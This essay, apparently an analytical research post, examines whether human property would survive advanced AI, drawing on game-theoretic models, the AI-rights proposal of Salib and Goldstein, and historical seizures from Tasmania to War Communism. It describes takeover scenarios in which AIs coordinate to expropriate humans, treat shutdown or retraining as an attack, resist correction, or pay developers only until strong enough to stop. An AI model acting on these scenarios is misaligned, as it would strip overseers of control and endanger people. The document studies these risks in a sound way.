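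Weekly doublings might be possible if AIs did the research that improves AI, and each improvement sped up the next. Assadi uses a model of this process by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two researchers who study the economics of AI. The model's result depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

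Better software gives AIs more research effort from the same chips, but improvements become harder to find. If AIs do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. That is about 35 percent longer if *r* is 0.7, and about 15 percent less time if *r* is 1.3.

The word "explosion" can suggest something faster than this. If *r* were 1.3 and the first doubling took six months, the tenth would still take about six weeks. Rivals might have time to catch up, or at least to notice. A larger *r* or a faster start would leave them much less time.

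Assadi considers the estimates of *r* extremely noisy. The one he trusts most, which is also the lowest, comes from the chess program Stockfish, whose researchers recorded how much work went into it over time. Studies of other fields, such as soybean yields, usually find an *r* below 1, but estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that *r* for AI was above 1 in recent years.

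He nevertheless puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 5 to 10 percent. Recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. An explosion would leave no time to make many new chips, and AIs would have to produce their own data. An AI in a sealed room can discover new facts about chess by playing itself, but not about geography. Assadi therefore expects research to yield less than it has so far.

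He seems right to lower his 50 percent, but cutting it by a factor of five to ten is a guess, because he doesn't calculate how much a shortage of chips or data would slow the research. His employer sells material for training AIs, so he probably knows the market well but has a commercial interest in its importance.

Evidence that AIs are doing more AI research is only an indirect test of his figure. Suppose that human and AI work simply add together and that people keep working as much as before. If AIs do a quarter of the total, research effort has grown by only a third. If they do 90 percent, it has grown tenfold, and if they do 99 percent, a hundredfold. A share of a quarter would show that AIs can do useful research, but not that a feedback loop had started. A rise from 90 to 99 percent would matter much more.

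As AIs do more AI research, people can rely less on their inability to do it. But Assadi's low figure depends mainly on how much that research would achieve, which a count of tasks or lines of code can't measure. The most informative test would be whether software improvement accelerates while the number of chips stays the same. When developers increase their research and buy more chips at the same time, it is hard to tell which caused the improvement.

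Another reason Assadi expects gradual change is that AIs don't gain skills in the same order as people. Early computers beat everyone at arithmetic but could do almost nothing else, and when he wrote in January 2026, the best AIs excelled at competitive programming but couldn't fully replace junior programmers. If AIs overtake people in different jobs at different times, the two will need each other for a period, and AIs will build up savings, contracts and habits inside the human legal system. This argument weakens as AIs become able to do nearly every job. It also doesn't show that the period will last long enough for AIs to come to depend on that system.

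Fast progress could also destroy the peace before any AI is dominant. Fearon shows that a party in decline may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. To apply his model to humans and AIs, let *w*₁ be the AIs' chance of winning a war this year and *w*₂ their chance from next year on. Let *c* be what a war would cost humans, counting one year's control of everything in dispute as 1, and let *δ* be how much a year's control is worth if it comes a year later. Humans do better to attack now if

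*δw*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Suppose *δ* is 0.95, so that permanent control of everything is worth 20, and that war costs humans 1. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning will soon jump from 20 to 90 percent. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 to humans. The best peace the AIs can credibly offer is worth about 2, because they can hand over everything this year but can't commit to being generous afterwards. Humans therefore attack, even though both sides would prefer an enforceable settlement. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only to 21 percent, humans would have no reason to attack.

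Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all three commitment problems Fearon describes. Fearon thinks the fear of decline seldom starts a war alone, and usually makes war more likely in combination with other causes. A war between humans and AIs would be a bad sign for property even if humans never came close to winning. Assadi told Filan that he was "not at all optimistic" about humans in a world where they committed a great deal of terrorism against AIs.

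AI progress could be slow and still be dangerous, or fast without producing a single winner. Filan asked about one AI that slowly pulled ahead without rivals, and 20 that quickly pulled ahead together. Assadi thought both would be worse than many AIs improving gradually, but better than one AI improving very fast. He had no strong view on which of Filan's two cases was worse.

### AIs that act as one

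Many AIs could have the same effect as a single dominant AI if they could easily agree on anything. Property rights help people plan and trade when they can't fully trust one another. AIs that trusted one another completely might not need them.

Assadi doubts that intelligence would bring such trust. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree because each has private information or can't commit to keeping a bargain. Fearon's example of private information is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. The Japanese government knew that its army was much stronger than Russia believed. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

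AIs plotting to rob humans would have to agree on who got what, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. They might share their source code to prove they were honest, but Assadi points out that neural networks are hard to understand, even for the networks themselves. They might also design another AI together to enforce their agreement. But one party could secretly build a weakness into the new AI, and the less capable parties might not be able to inspect it. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly.

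Copies seem to be a more serious problem for his argument. A million copies of one AI that all wanted the same outcome in the world would have little to bargain about. Filan also noted that AIs could more easily check whether they were alike, since developers can keep records of how they trained each one. If three models did most of the world's work, Grace's plotter might need only two recruits, even with millions of copies running. Copies that each wanted wealth for themselves would still compete, and so would copies whose goals drifted apart after years in different jobs. People's protection therefore depends on the number of AIs with separate interests, which nobody can determine by counting computers.

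AIs might also coordinate with each other much better than humans do, though not perfectly, and leave humans out. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. In Assadi's view, parties who start out in the same property system can keep dealing with each other on terms the simpler one understands. The clearest case he knows of profitable total expropriation, the colonisation of Tasmania, was between peoples who shared no legal system.

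Amazon does not steal from an ice-cream seller, which shows that a big difference in sophistication need not lead to theft. But a court stronger than Amazon protects the seller, and Amazon would gain little by taking his cart. We can learn little from this example about what Amazon would do if it and a few similar companies ran the courts.

Filan suggested that AIs might develop an ability as far beyond human language as language is beyond animal signals. They might, for example, run accurate simulations of one another before making a deal. Assadi thought that people might learn to take part in some of these arrangements. He added that AIs without the new ability would also fear exclusion, so they would have a reason to defend humans. That could protect humans only while those AIs still had significant power.

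### A rule that only AIs may own property

The remaining danger is that AIs could keep property rights for themselves and abolish them for humans. They would only need a shared expectation that AIs would keep their rights and humans would lose theirs, even if they had no single leader and didn't fully trust each other.

Grace explains that such an obvious line is dangerous because it makes a seizure easier to organise. Each AI can guess which side the others will take without asking them, so a plotter needs fewer risky conversations. The line also makes the seizure less alarming as a precedent. If no other division in society is as clear, robbing humans looks like a special case, and no AI has to conclude that it will be next. In the model, *k* and *p* would both fall.

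Assadi asks why AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans rather than somewhere else. Most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and those that do seldom lead to wars of extermination. He thinks denying AIs legal rights would make the division between humans and AIs far more salient, which is one of his reasons for wanting to grant those rights.

His point about war is more reassuring about extermination than about property, because AIs could vote to abolish human ownership even if they remained divided about everything else.

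Like Hanson, Grace wants humans and machines to live intermingled under the same laws. Separate laws would mark in advance where the law could stop applying, while a vast range of machines and human-machine combinations would blur that line. Shared ownership might help for a similar reason. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, AIs that wanted to take the human shares would have to show the remaining shareholders why their own shares were still safe.

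But AIs might find it easy to give that assurance. Any AI might become idle, outdated or unpopular and lose its property under a rule against such owners, but none would ever become a biological human. AIs would therefore fear a rule against human ownership less than Filan's rule against unproductive owners, unless they believed that a majority willing to break one promise would break others.

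## Historical cases of mass expropriation

If AIs treated humans as a special case, the AIs could take human property without fearing for their own. Conquerors and revolutionaries have made similar choices, and both sides cite them as evidence. Chalmers mentions dealings between indigenous and invading societies as a sign that AIs might ignore human law even if their values were much like ours. Assadi thinks that people exaggerate how often conquerors took everything, and that the conquerors who did usually acted against their own interests.

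Chalmers makes his point in parentheses and doesn't name any historical cases. Assadi discusses several cases, but said on the AXRP podcast that he was not an expert on American policy towards the Cherokee.

### Tasmania

British colonists settled Tasmania in 1803 and soon wanted its hunting grounds for their sheep. They had little need for Aboriginal workers because Britain sent them convicts. By 1818 fewer than 2,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians remained, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Black Line*. Colonists kidnapped many women and children, and from about 1824 the two sides fought the Black War.

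So That We Remember, an Australian history website, estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the east of the island when the war began, and that colonists killed about 600 of them. Over eight years, that is at least 750 deaths a year for every 10,000 people. The recorded rate for colonists was 15 per 10,000, a fiftieth as high. Even that was half the rate at which Australians died in the First World War.

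Assadi doubts that Tasmania, his clearest case of profitable total expropriation, tells us much about AI, because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples did not start out under the same property system. But on paper they did share a legal system. The government put up picture boards promising equal justice, a policy The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War* calls starkly at odds with the brutality of the conflict. British law treated Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown but did not recognise their ownership of the land. Being part of a legal system does little to protect what people have if its courts don't recognise it as property.

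The governor had declared martial law in November 1828, before the boards went up, which in effect let colonists kill Aboriginal people without fear of prosecution. But a historian in the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) finds that most of the Aboriginal deaths came earlier, under ordinary law.

Assadi also goes too far in saying that the colonists had nobody to negotiate with. At the end of 1831, after talks with a government agent, the resistance leader Tongerlongerter and the other survivors of his group agreed to stop fighting. The government moved about 200 survivors from across Tasmania to Flinders Island (Assadi calls it Baffin Island), where most of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend largely from women who had lived with seal hunters or colonists.

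The war was expensive for the colonists. In Still We Rise's *Tasmanian Aboriginals & the Black War* (2020), the historian Nicholas Clements says that whole communities abandoned their farms in fear. In 1830 about 2,200 soldiers and civilians formed a human chain called the Black Line and spent weeks marching across the island, but they captured only two people. Someone quoted in the same article says the operation cost the colony's entire annual revenue, though this is best treated as a rough figure. Even if it is right, the colonists gained permanent possession of almost the whole island in exchange for a year's revenue.

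### The Cherokee

The Cherokee were in a much better legal position. The United States recognised their territory in treaties of 1785 and 1791, and the second guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. By the late 1820s they had done most of what a weaker people could do to fit into a stronger people's legal system. Many were settled farmers, and they had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script.

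Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land, especially after prospectors found gold there. It declared Cherokee law void and barred Cherokee people from testifying against whites in its courts. In 1830 Congress passed a law to move eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi. The House vote was 102 to 97.

Georgia sentenced Samuel Worcester, a white missionary, to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without the state's permission. He appealed, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, because treaties and federal law governed dealings with the Cherokee. Georgia still kept Worcester in prison until January 1833 and gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop the state.

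In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's approval, signed a treaty that sold all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. Most Cherokee objected, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. Soldiers began rounding people up in 1838. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps or on the journey, though historians dispute the number. Most Cherokee survived, and their nation continued on the land they were forced to move to.

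The Cherokee case supports Chalmers more strongly than the Tasmanian case does. The Cherokee had recognised title, powerful allies and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, and still lost nearly everything they owned in the east. Grace's coalition enforcement, in which a large group sides with whoever is attacked, came within a few votes of working in Congress, but the Cherokee's allies could not make the president or the state act.

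Assadi blames removal on Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He argues that removal was irrational because it taught other tribes that American promises were worthless, which made later wars longer and costlier. The United States spent at least $30 million fighting the Seminole of Florida between 1835 and 1842. But that war began a day before the Cherokee signed their treaty, so the Seminole were resisting their own removal rather than reacting to the betrayal of the Cherokee. Assadi doesn't estimate how much the betrayal added to the cost of later wars, or what the land was worth.

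The people who gained were also not the ones who paid. A Georgian who won a farm in the lottery got it almost free, while taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers. A seizure can be bad for a society as a whole and still be well worth it for the people who push for it. Likewise, if AIs have separate interests, some could gain from seizing human property even if the seizure is bad for AIs as a group.

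The alternative Assadi prefers, Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, was not generous either. The government would teach tribes modern farming and then press them to sell the land they no longer needed. Assadi guesses that they might have needed only 10 percent of their land. He calls the plan economically rational but does not claim it was just. If AIs followed a similar plan, people might be comfortable, but they would have sold most of what they owned under pressure.

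### The British Raj

In 1901 Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians, with fewer than 200,000 British people living in India. It needed Indians to grow crops, collect taxes and serve in its army, and it could not have replaced them with settlers.

Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. His example is Hyderabad, whose ruler kept his state until the army of independent India took it in 1948. Hyderabad was one of more than 500 princely states, which covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent when the British left. Their rulers had given up control of defence and foreign affairs, but most kept their palaces, their land and much of their revenue.

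From 1848, Lord Dalhousie, who governed India for the East India Company, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and refused to recognise the heirs they had adopted. In 1856 he annexed the large state of Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly. The annexations helped cause a great rebellion the next year. In 1858 the British announced that they were confiscating nearly all the land in Awadh, then gave most of it back to landlords who submitted. Queen Victoria promised the same year to respect the rights of India's princes.

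The Indian case is good evidence for Assadi's view that those who seize property can lose more than they gain. But Indian landowners could raise armies, and the British found them useful for keeping order in the countryside. Humans living on their savings among superintelligences might be unable to help the superintelligences or cause them trouble.

British rule in India also shows how owners can keep their titles but lose most of their income. In Bengal, the East India Company gave landlords secure, saleable estates in 1793 in return for a fixed tax that at first took about nine-tenths of the rent. The Company auctioned the estates of landlords who fell behind. People who owned nothing had even less protection. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, many of them landless labourers who could not afford rice.

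### War Communism

Russia in 1918–21 is Assadi's main evidence that total expropriation ruins an economy. The Bolsheviks seized property from people who lived under the same laws as they did, and rewrote those laws to do it. On AXRP, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two-thirds.

*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income year by year. The changes below come from its estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union, at 1913 prices.

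| | 1913–17 | 1917–21 | 1913–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | −27% | −78% | −84% |
| All industry | −25% | −66% | −74% |
| Agriculture | −20% | −44% | −55% |
| National income | −18% | −54% | −62% |

Assadi's figure of an 80 percent decline is about right for large-scale industry but too high for industry as a whole, because small workshops declined much less. His 40 percent fall in grain output is close to the fall in total farm output after 1917, but that total includes livestock and other crops, so it is only an indirect check. Money wages fell further than he says, to about 4 percent of their pre-war value, but workers also lived on goods from their factories, barter and public supplies.

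Comparing Russia's output in 1913 with its output in 1921 greatly exaggerates the damage done by confiscation. About a third of the decline in both industry and agriculture came by 1917, before Bolshevik policy could have had much effect. The rest coincided with a civil war, very high inflation and the loss of Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of Russia's grain.

Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, try to separate these causes. Half of the decline in large-scale industry happened in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the losses were concentrated in sectors the state nationalised early, which suggests that nationalisation contributed. But Russia also left the First World War that year, so factories lost their military orders. Some of the decline would probably have happened under any government.

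Farming offers a better comparison, because the fighting did not reach every province. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent in those without it. Rye yields in the central grain region fell by more than 30 percent where there was fighting and by more than 20 percent where there wasn't. Local fighting therefore explains less than half of either decline. Confiscation does not explain all of the remainder, since peaceful provinces also lost men to the armies and could no longer buy manufactured goods. One historian argues that even without confiscation, peasants had no reason to grow a surplus, because there was nothing to exchange it for.

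The economy also failed to recover when the fighting died down. In March 1921 the Bolsheviks announced that they would restore markets, and output began to grow in 1922. Terrible weather in 1921 had delayed the recovery and worsened a famine in which hunger and disease may have killed more than five million people. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the economic disruption, but they say nobody has yet made a definitive study.

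Assadi's claim holds only in a weaker form, because his figures also include the damage from two wars. Total expropriation probably did enormous damage, but the Bolshevik leaders kept power. According to Harrison and Markevich, they intensified the policy in 1920 as the civil war was ending, and gave it up only when rebellious sailors and peasants threatened them with another civil war.

### Whether robbing outsiders endangered insiders

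Assadi's precedent argument requires members of the stronger group to fear that robbing outsiders will make their own property less safe, so showing that seizures were costly is not enough. Tasmania and Georgia provide little evidence of this fear. Tasmanian colonists abandoned farms because they were afraid of Aboriginal raids, not because they thought the governor would take the farms next. White Georgians entered the lottery for Cherokee land, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected the state to take it back. The American economy kept growing strongly for the rest of the century. Direct evidence, such as land prices or interest rates before and after each seizure, would be a better test.

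American courts treated white and Native American property differently even before the Cherokee were removed. In 1810 the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from cancelling land sales to white buyers, even though the original sale involved bribery. In 1823 it held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. A white landowner could reasonably conclude that the removal of the Cherokee did not make his own title less secure.

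Filan raised the possibility that one seizure could make the next easier. He imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of attempting a seizure. If 200 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try would be 63 percent. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible and found it somewhat concerning, though he hoped that AIs would police one another.

Cherokee removal was followed by a chain reaction of seizures, but the land was taken from other Native Americans. From 1887 the government divided tribal lands into individual plots and sold much of what was left over, and in the 1890s it extended this policy to the Cherokee's new territory. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Similarly, if AIs had a clear rule against human ownership, one seizure from humans might lead to more, while AI property stayed safe.

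In Russia, expropriation spread to people who had gained from it. The Bolsheviks began with the estates of the aristocracy and the Church, and peasant communities took much of that land. Within months the government was taking the peasants' grain. It first accused only richer peasants of hoarding, then made whole villages responsible for delivering it. By November 1920 the government had nationalised even workshops with one or two workers.

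Russian peasants therefore had good reason to fear that their own land would be taken next, but they took the landlords' fields anyway. Perhaps they didn't foresee what the Bolsheviks would do, or perhaps they wanted the land enough to take the risk. The precedent argument works only if AIs see the danger in time and give it enough weight.

Assadi's example from Nazi Germany has the same weakness. Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor famous for the lines that begin "First they came", initially supported Hitler. He recognised the danger and turned against the regime only after it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

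The Bolshevik seizures in Russia are also an imperfect model for AIs taking property only from humans. The Bolsheviks opposed private property in general, so their attack on landlords warned all other owners that they could be next. AIs that wanted to keep their own property would have strong reason to present a seizure from humans as an exception, as white Americans did when they took Cherokee land.

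### Limits of the comparison

Total expropriation looks more or less rare depending on which conquests one counts. Assadi mentions that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax northern China rather than kill its people and turn it into pasture. In both cases the conquerors needed local people to work, pay taxes or help them govern. Settlers who wanted land and had their own workers took far more in Tasmania, Georgia, and much of Australia and North America. Humans who owned valuable land but could offer a superintelligence no useful work would be more like the peoples those settlers displaced.

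Even settlers sometimes needed the people they displaced, as guides, traders or allies. They had nothing like a superintelligence's intellectual advantage over humans, and many of them died. A superintelligence might take the same property with much smaller losses, so in this respect the historical cases probably make expropriation look harder than it would be for AIs.

Other differences favour humans. Many conquerors despised the people they robbed, or wanted land for their own nation whatever the consequences, and AIs need not have such motives. Assadi's best reason for hope is that AIs may develop within human institutions, whereas British colonists brought their own courts to Tasmania. The Cherokee adopted many American institutions and still lost their land, but they never controlled the courts, the army or the state that wanted it. Humans control the courts, armies and governments today,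 and could use that power to set the terms on which AIs first own property.

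## Giving AI systems legal rights to reduce conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, recommends giving AI systems legal rights before they are strong enough to demand them, in order to protect people rather than to benefit the AIs. Capable AIs could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as companies already can. They would have to pursue goals and respond to incentives, but would not have to be conscious or share human values.

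Grace and Assadi expect other AIs to defend human owners out of fear that they would be robbed next. Salib and Goldstein model humans and a misaligned AI as two players with no allies, so peace can only come from what each can gain by dealing with the other.

### Why each side would attack

Their AI has moderate power. It has some chance of escaping human control, but it can't fight humans without risk. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Switching the AI off, retraining it and forcing it to work only for people all count as human attacks, because they stop it from pursuing its own goals. An AI attack is an attempt to permanently disempower or destroy humanity.

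| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

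Only the order of the payoffs matters. If a surprise attack brought the attacker only 2,500, for example, neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They argue that threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off if they can, and the threat of a lesser penalty would add little deterrence.

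### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

Humans could try to prevent conflict by promising AIs that nobody will needlessly delete them, switch them off for good or change their goals. Humans could still make them work all day. In the model, this would lead to peace if the AI believed the promise. The AI's payoff would be 1,500 from obeying, compared with 1,000 from fighting, and humans would get 3,500 from its work, compared with 3,000 from leaving it alone.

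Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising to protect an AI would reduce conflict. Each protection requires humans to give something up, so humans always have a reason to break the promise. Fearon's argument about declining powers implies that they have even more reason if they expect the AI to grow stronger.

The remedy also depends on the exact payoffs. If a surprise attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount can satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

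Humans could break a promise to respect an AI's bank account just as easily. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would then lose everything they hoped to gain from future trade with the AI. This trade, more than the legal right, makes the promise believable. AIs would still need some protection from harm, which the right to sue provides. Salib and Goldstein write that if humans could destroy an AI at will, their offers to it would be more like threats than bargains.

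### From one war to many small trades

Ordinary buying and selling can also be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather take what the other provides and give nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, while a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheater ends up with 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

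Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce smaller bargains. In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Salib gave the example of humans trading an AI time on their chips, which it would use for its own strange purposes, for a cure for one kind of cancer. Filan asked why reputation would not be enough, since companies that cheat lose customers. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He added that if a developer took all the money in its AI's digital wallet today, the law would treat the money as the developer's own.

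Trade can continue for many rounds after a war would have ended. If each side earns 3 a round from trade, it will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. If both sides expect to trade for longer than that, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

Mutual attack is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, either side should attack if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than about 0.1 percent. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Salib and Goldstein are right that large enough gains would make peace the safer choice, but the gains must be well above the minimum.

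Impatience could make such gains impossible. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But if there is one round a day and the AI values each year's gains 25 percent less than the previous year's, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000 to it. The payoffs are only illustrative, so 25 percent is not a general threshold, but with any payoffs, a sufficiently impatient AI would not choose peace.

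The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. But an AI that traded for 1,000 rounds and then attacked would presumably keep most of the 3,000 it had gained. Each side's incentive to keep the peace therefore depends on how much future trade is worth. If both sides could foresee when humans would run out of things to sell, the AI would plan to attack by then, and humans would have reason to attack first.

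Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people had a trading partner who could do everything better than they could.

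### What humans could sell

Humans now own the computers, land and power stations that an AI would need, but they can sell each of these only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that after those sales their argument depends on human labour. They expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every task, but think AIs might still hire people because of comparative advantage, the idea behind Ricardo's law. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than an AI would.

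Suppose an AI and a person can each spend a day either proving theorems or repairing machines.

| | Proofs in a day | Repairs in a day | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 proofs |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 proof |

The AI is better at both proofs and repairs, but it gives up 10 proofs for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives her 5 proofs for a repair, it has 5 more than if it had made the repair itself. She ends the day with 5 proofs instead of the one she could have produced. Any rate between 1 and 10 proofs per repair leaves both better off.

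But her wage can't rise above 10 proofs, because at that price the AI might as well do the repair itself. Suppose the farmland that feeds her for a day could instead hold solar panels that power enough computing for 50 extra proofs. If she has to rent the land at that price, she can't earn enough to eat and starves, even though she gains from trade.

Better AI makes this worse. If the AI becomes a hundred times as productive at both tasks and uses no more energy, it still gives up 10 proofs for each repair it does, so the limit on her wage does not change. But the farmland could now yield 5,000 proofs. If she owned the farmland, she could refuse to give it up, and that might keep her alive even if she couldn't live on her work.

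Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They write that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI short of chips would be much less dangerous, because people don't need chips to survive, and the AI could pay them in food and energy it hardly needed. They also suggest that a more powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That would remove one conflict but could create another, since fusion adds heat to a planet that people need to keep cool.

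### Trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this comparison misunderstands why humans don't. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects or looking for leaks inside walls, and humans couldn't get that work done by stealing from them.

Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. If they wanted $5 a day, she thinks they could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner charges. But nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise of their own. AIs can talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle. She thinks people could make a simple deal with an AI without understanding its most advanced ideas.

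Grace admits that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans, because ants can do things that people can't. She adds that even a creature without skills can be useful by moving out of the way. For example, people would gladly leave a plate of honey in the garden if it persuaded ants to leave the house.

That kind of deal might save human lives, but it gives little reason to hope that people's property would be secure. If an AI offers people a shelter in exchange for the land they live on, and would otherwise kill them, the deal makes them better off only because the alternative is death.

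Being able to communicate with a trading partner also doesn't guarantee that the partner is worth keeping. People who could talk to ants might still choose to build a small pipe-cleaning robot rather than give ants sugar to do the work. Soares raised the same worry about AIs and people. Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that weakness alone makes trade impossible, but it doesn't show that humans will always have something to sell.

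### Wages as a reward for alignment

Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but his proposal doesn't need them to hire people, because it relies on their fear of being robbed next. In his example, an AI that wants only paperclips could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips, and might prefer this to a risky revolution.

Assadi also thinks that rights would change which AIs companies build, whereas Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given. If AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to pay it back. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train an AI that then earns $3 billion after running costs. A company that owned the AI would keep all $3 billion, but if the AI owned its earnings, the company would lose money unless the AI handed over at least $1 billion. Assadi concludes that companies would have more reason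 to solve alignment, because only an aligned AI would hand over the money.

Companies already have some reason to align their AIs. Salib told Filan that an AI that does what OpenAI wants 80 percent of the time is worth much more to the company than one that does so 70 percent of the time. Rights would add pressure mainly by making mistakes harder to correct. A company that can't retrain an AI without its consent has to get the AI's goals right beforehand.

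But this rewards developers for making AIs that pay them, which is much narrower than making AIs safe. An AI could pay faithfully and care nothing about anyone else, or pay only until it was strong enough to stop. Companies might also build AIs just below the level that qualified for rights, or move to a country that granted none. If the law instead let developers collect training costs as a debt, more of them would stay in business. But they would no longer need the AI to want to pay, so most of the incentive Assadi describes would disappear.

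### Paying for a later takeover

An AI that owned its earnings could become rich quickly. It could work without sleep, would not need to support a family, and could spend its profits on chips to earn more. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then use its wealth to become strong enough to destroy humanity. But they argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so granting it rights would at worst delay a war.

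Delaying a war could still be disastrous if humans would be less likely to win it later. Suppose they have a 50 percent chance of winning now and no chance later, and that losing means extinction. If war is certain without rights, then rights improve people's chances of survival only if trade is more than 50 percent likely to keep the peace for good. If war without rights is only 40 percent likely, people already have an 80 percent chance of surviving, so trade must be more than 80 percent likely to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's case for taking the risk therefore depends heavily on their premise that war is nearly certain, which comes from the payoffs they chose.

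Under the proposal, the rights would come with duties. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report what they used their computers for. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation had brought an AI to being ungovernable, even if no one had yet been harmed. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

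These duties forbid some actions that would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so they also reduce what it gains from keeping the peace. And humans would have to catch violations by AIs that might be much cleverer than they are.

AIs can be copied, which makes their rights harder to define. If each copy counts as a person, a company could create a million new owners or voters by copying one AI. If all copies count as one person, a crime by one could bankrupt the rest. An AI might also borrow money, give it to a copy and delete itself, leaving it unclear whether the copy owes the debt. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, partly because many coordinated copies could upset the incentives for peace.

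No set of rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no risk or losses and gained nothing from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein say that in that case "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful for this to be true, because even a small loss in war or a small gain from trade would favour peace. But feeding people and leaving them land also takes resources the AI could use itself. In the example of the repairs, an AI that could win a war with few losses would save at most 10 proofs by hiring the woman, but could get 50 from the land that feeds her, so it could prefer the land even if it were far from omnipotent.

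### Survival in exchange for a smaller share

Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it could leave humans with much less of the world's wealth than successful control of AI would. Suppose AIs do nine-tenths of the world's work. If humans own the AIs, humans receive the pay for all the world's work. If the AIs own their wages, humans receive the pay for the remaining tenth, plus income from their property and any taxes they collect from the AIs. The AIs could then legally use their savings to buy more of what humans own.

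So legal rights for AI systems might make human extinction less likely but marginalisation more likely. That trade-off could be well worth making for someone who mainly wants her family to live, but not for someone who cares mostly about how the whole future is used.

The choice would be easier if developers could reliably control AIs, since humans could then both survive and keep what the AIs produced. Salib and Goldstein would prefer that governments ban powerful AI agents until developers can make them safe, but they doubt that a ban would work worldwide. Their proposal is a fallback in case developers build misaligned AIs anyway.

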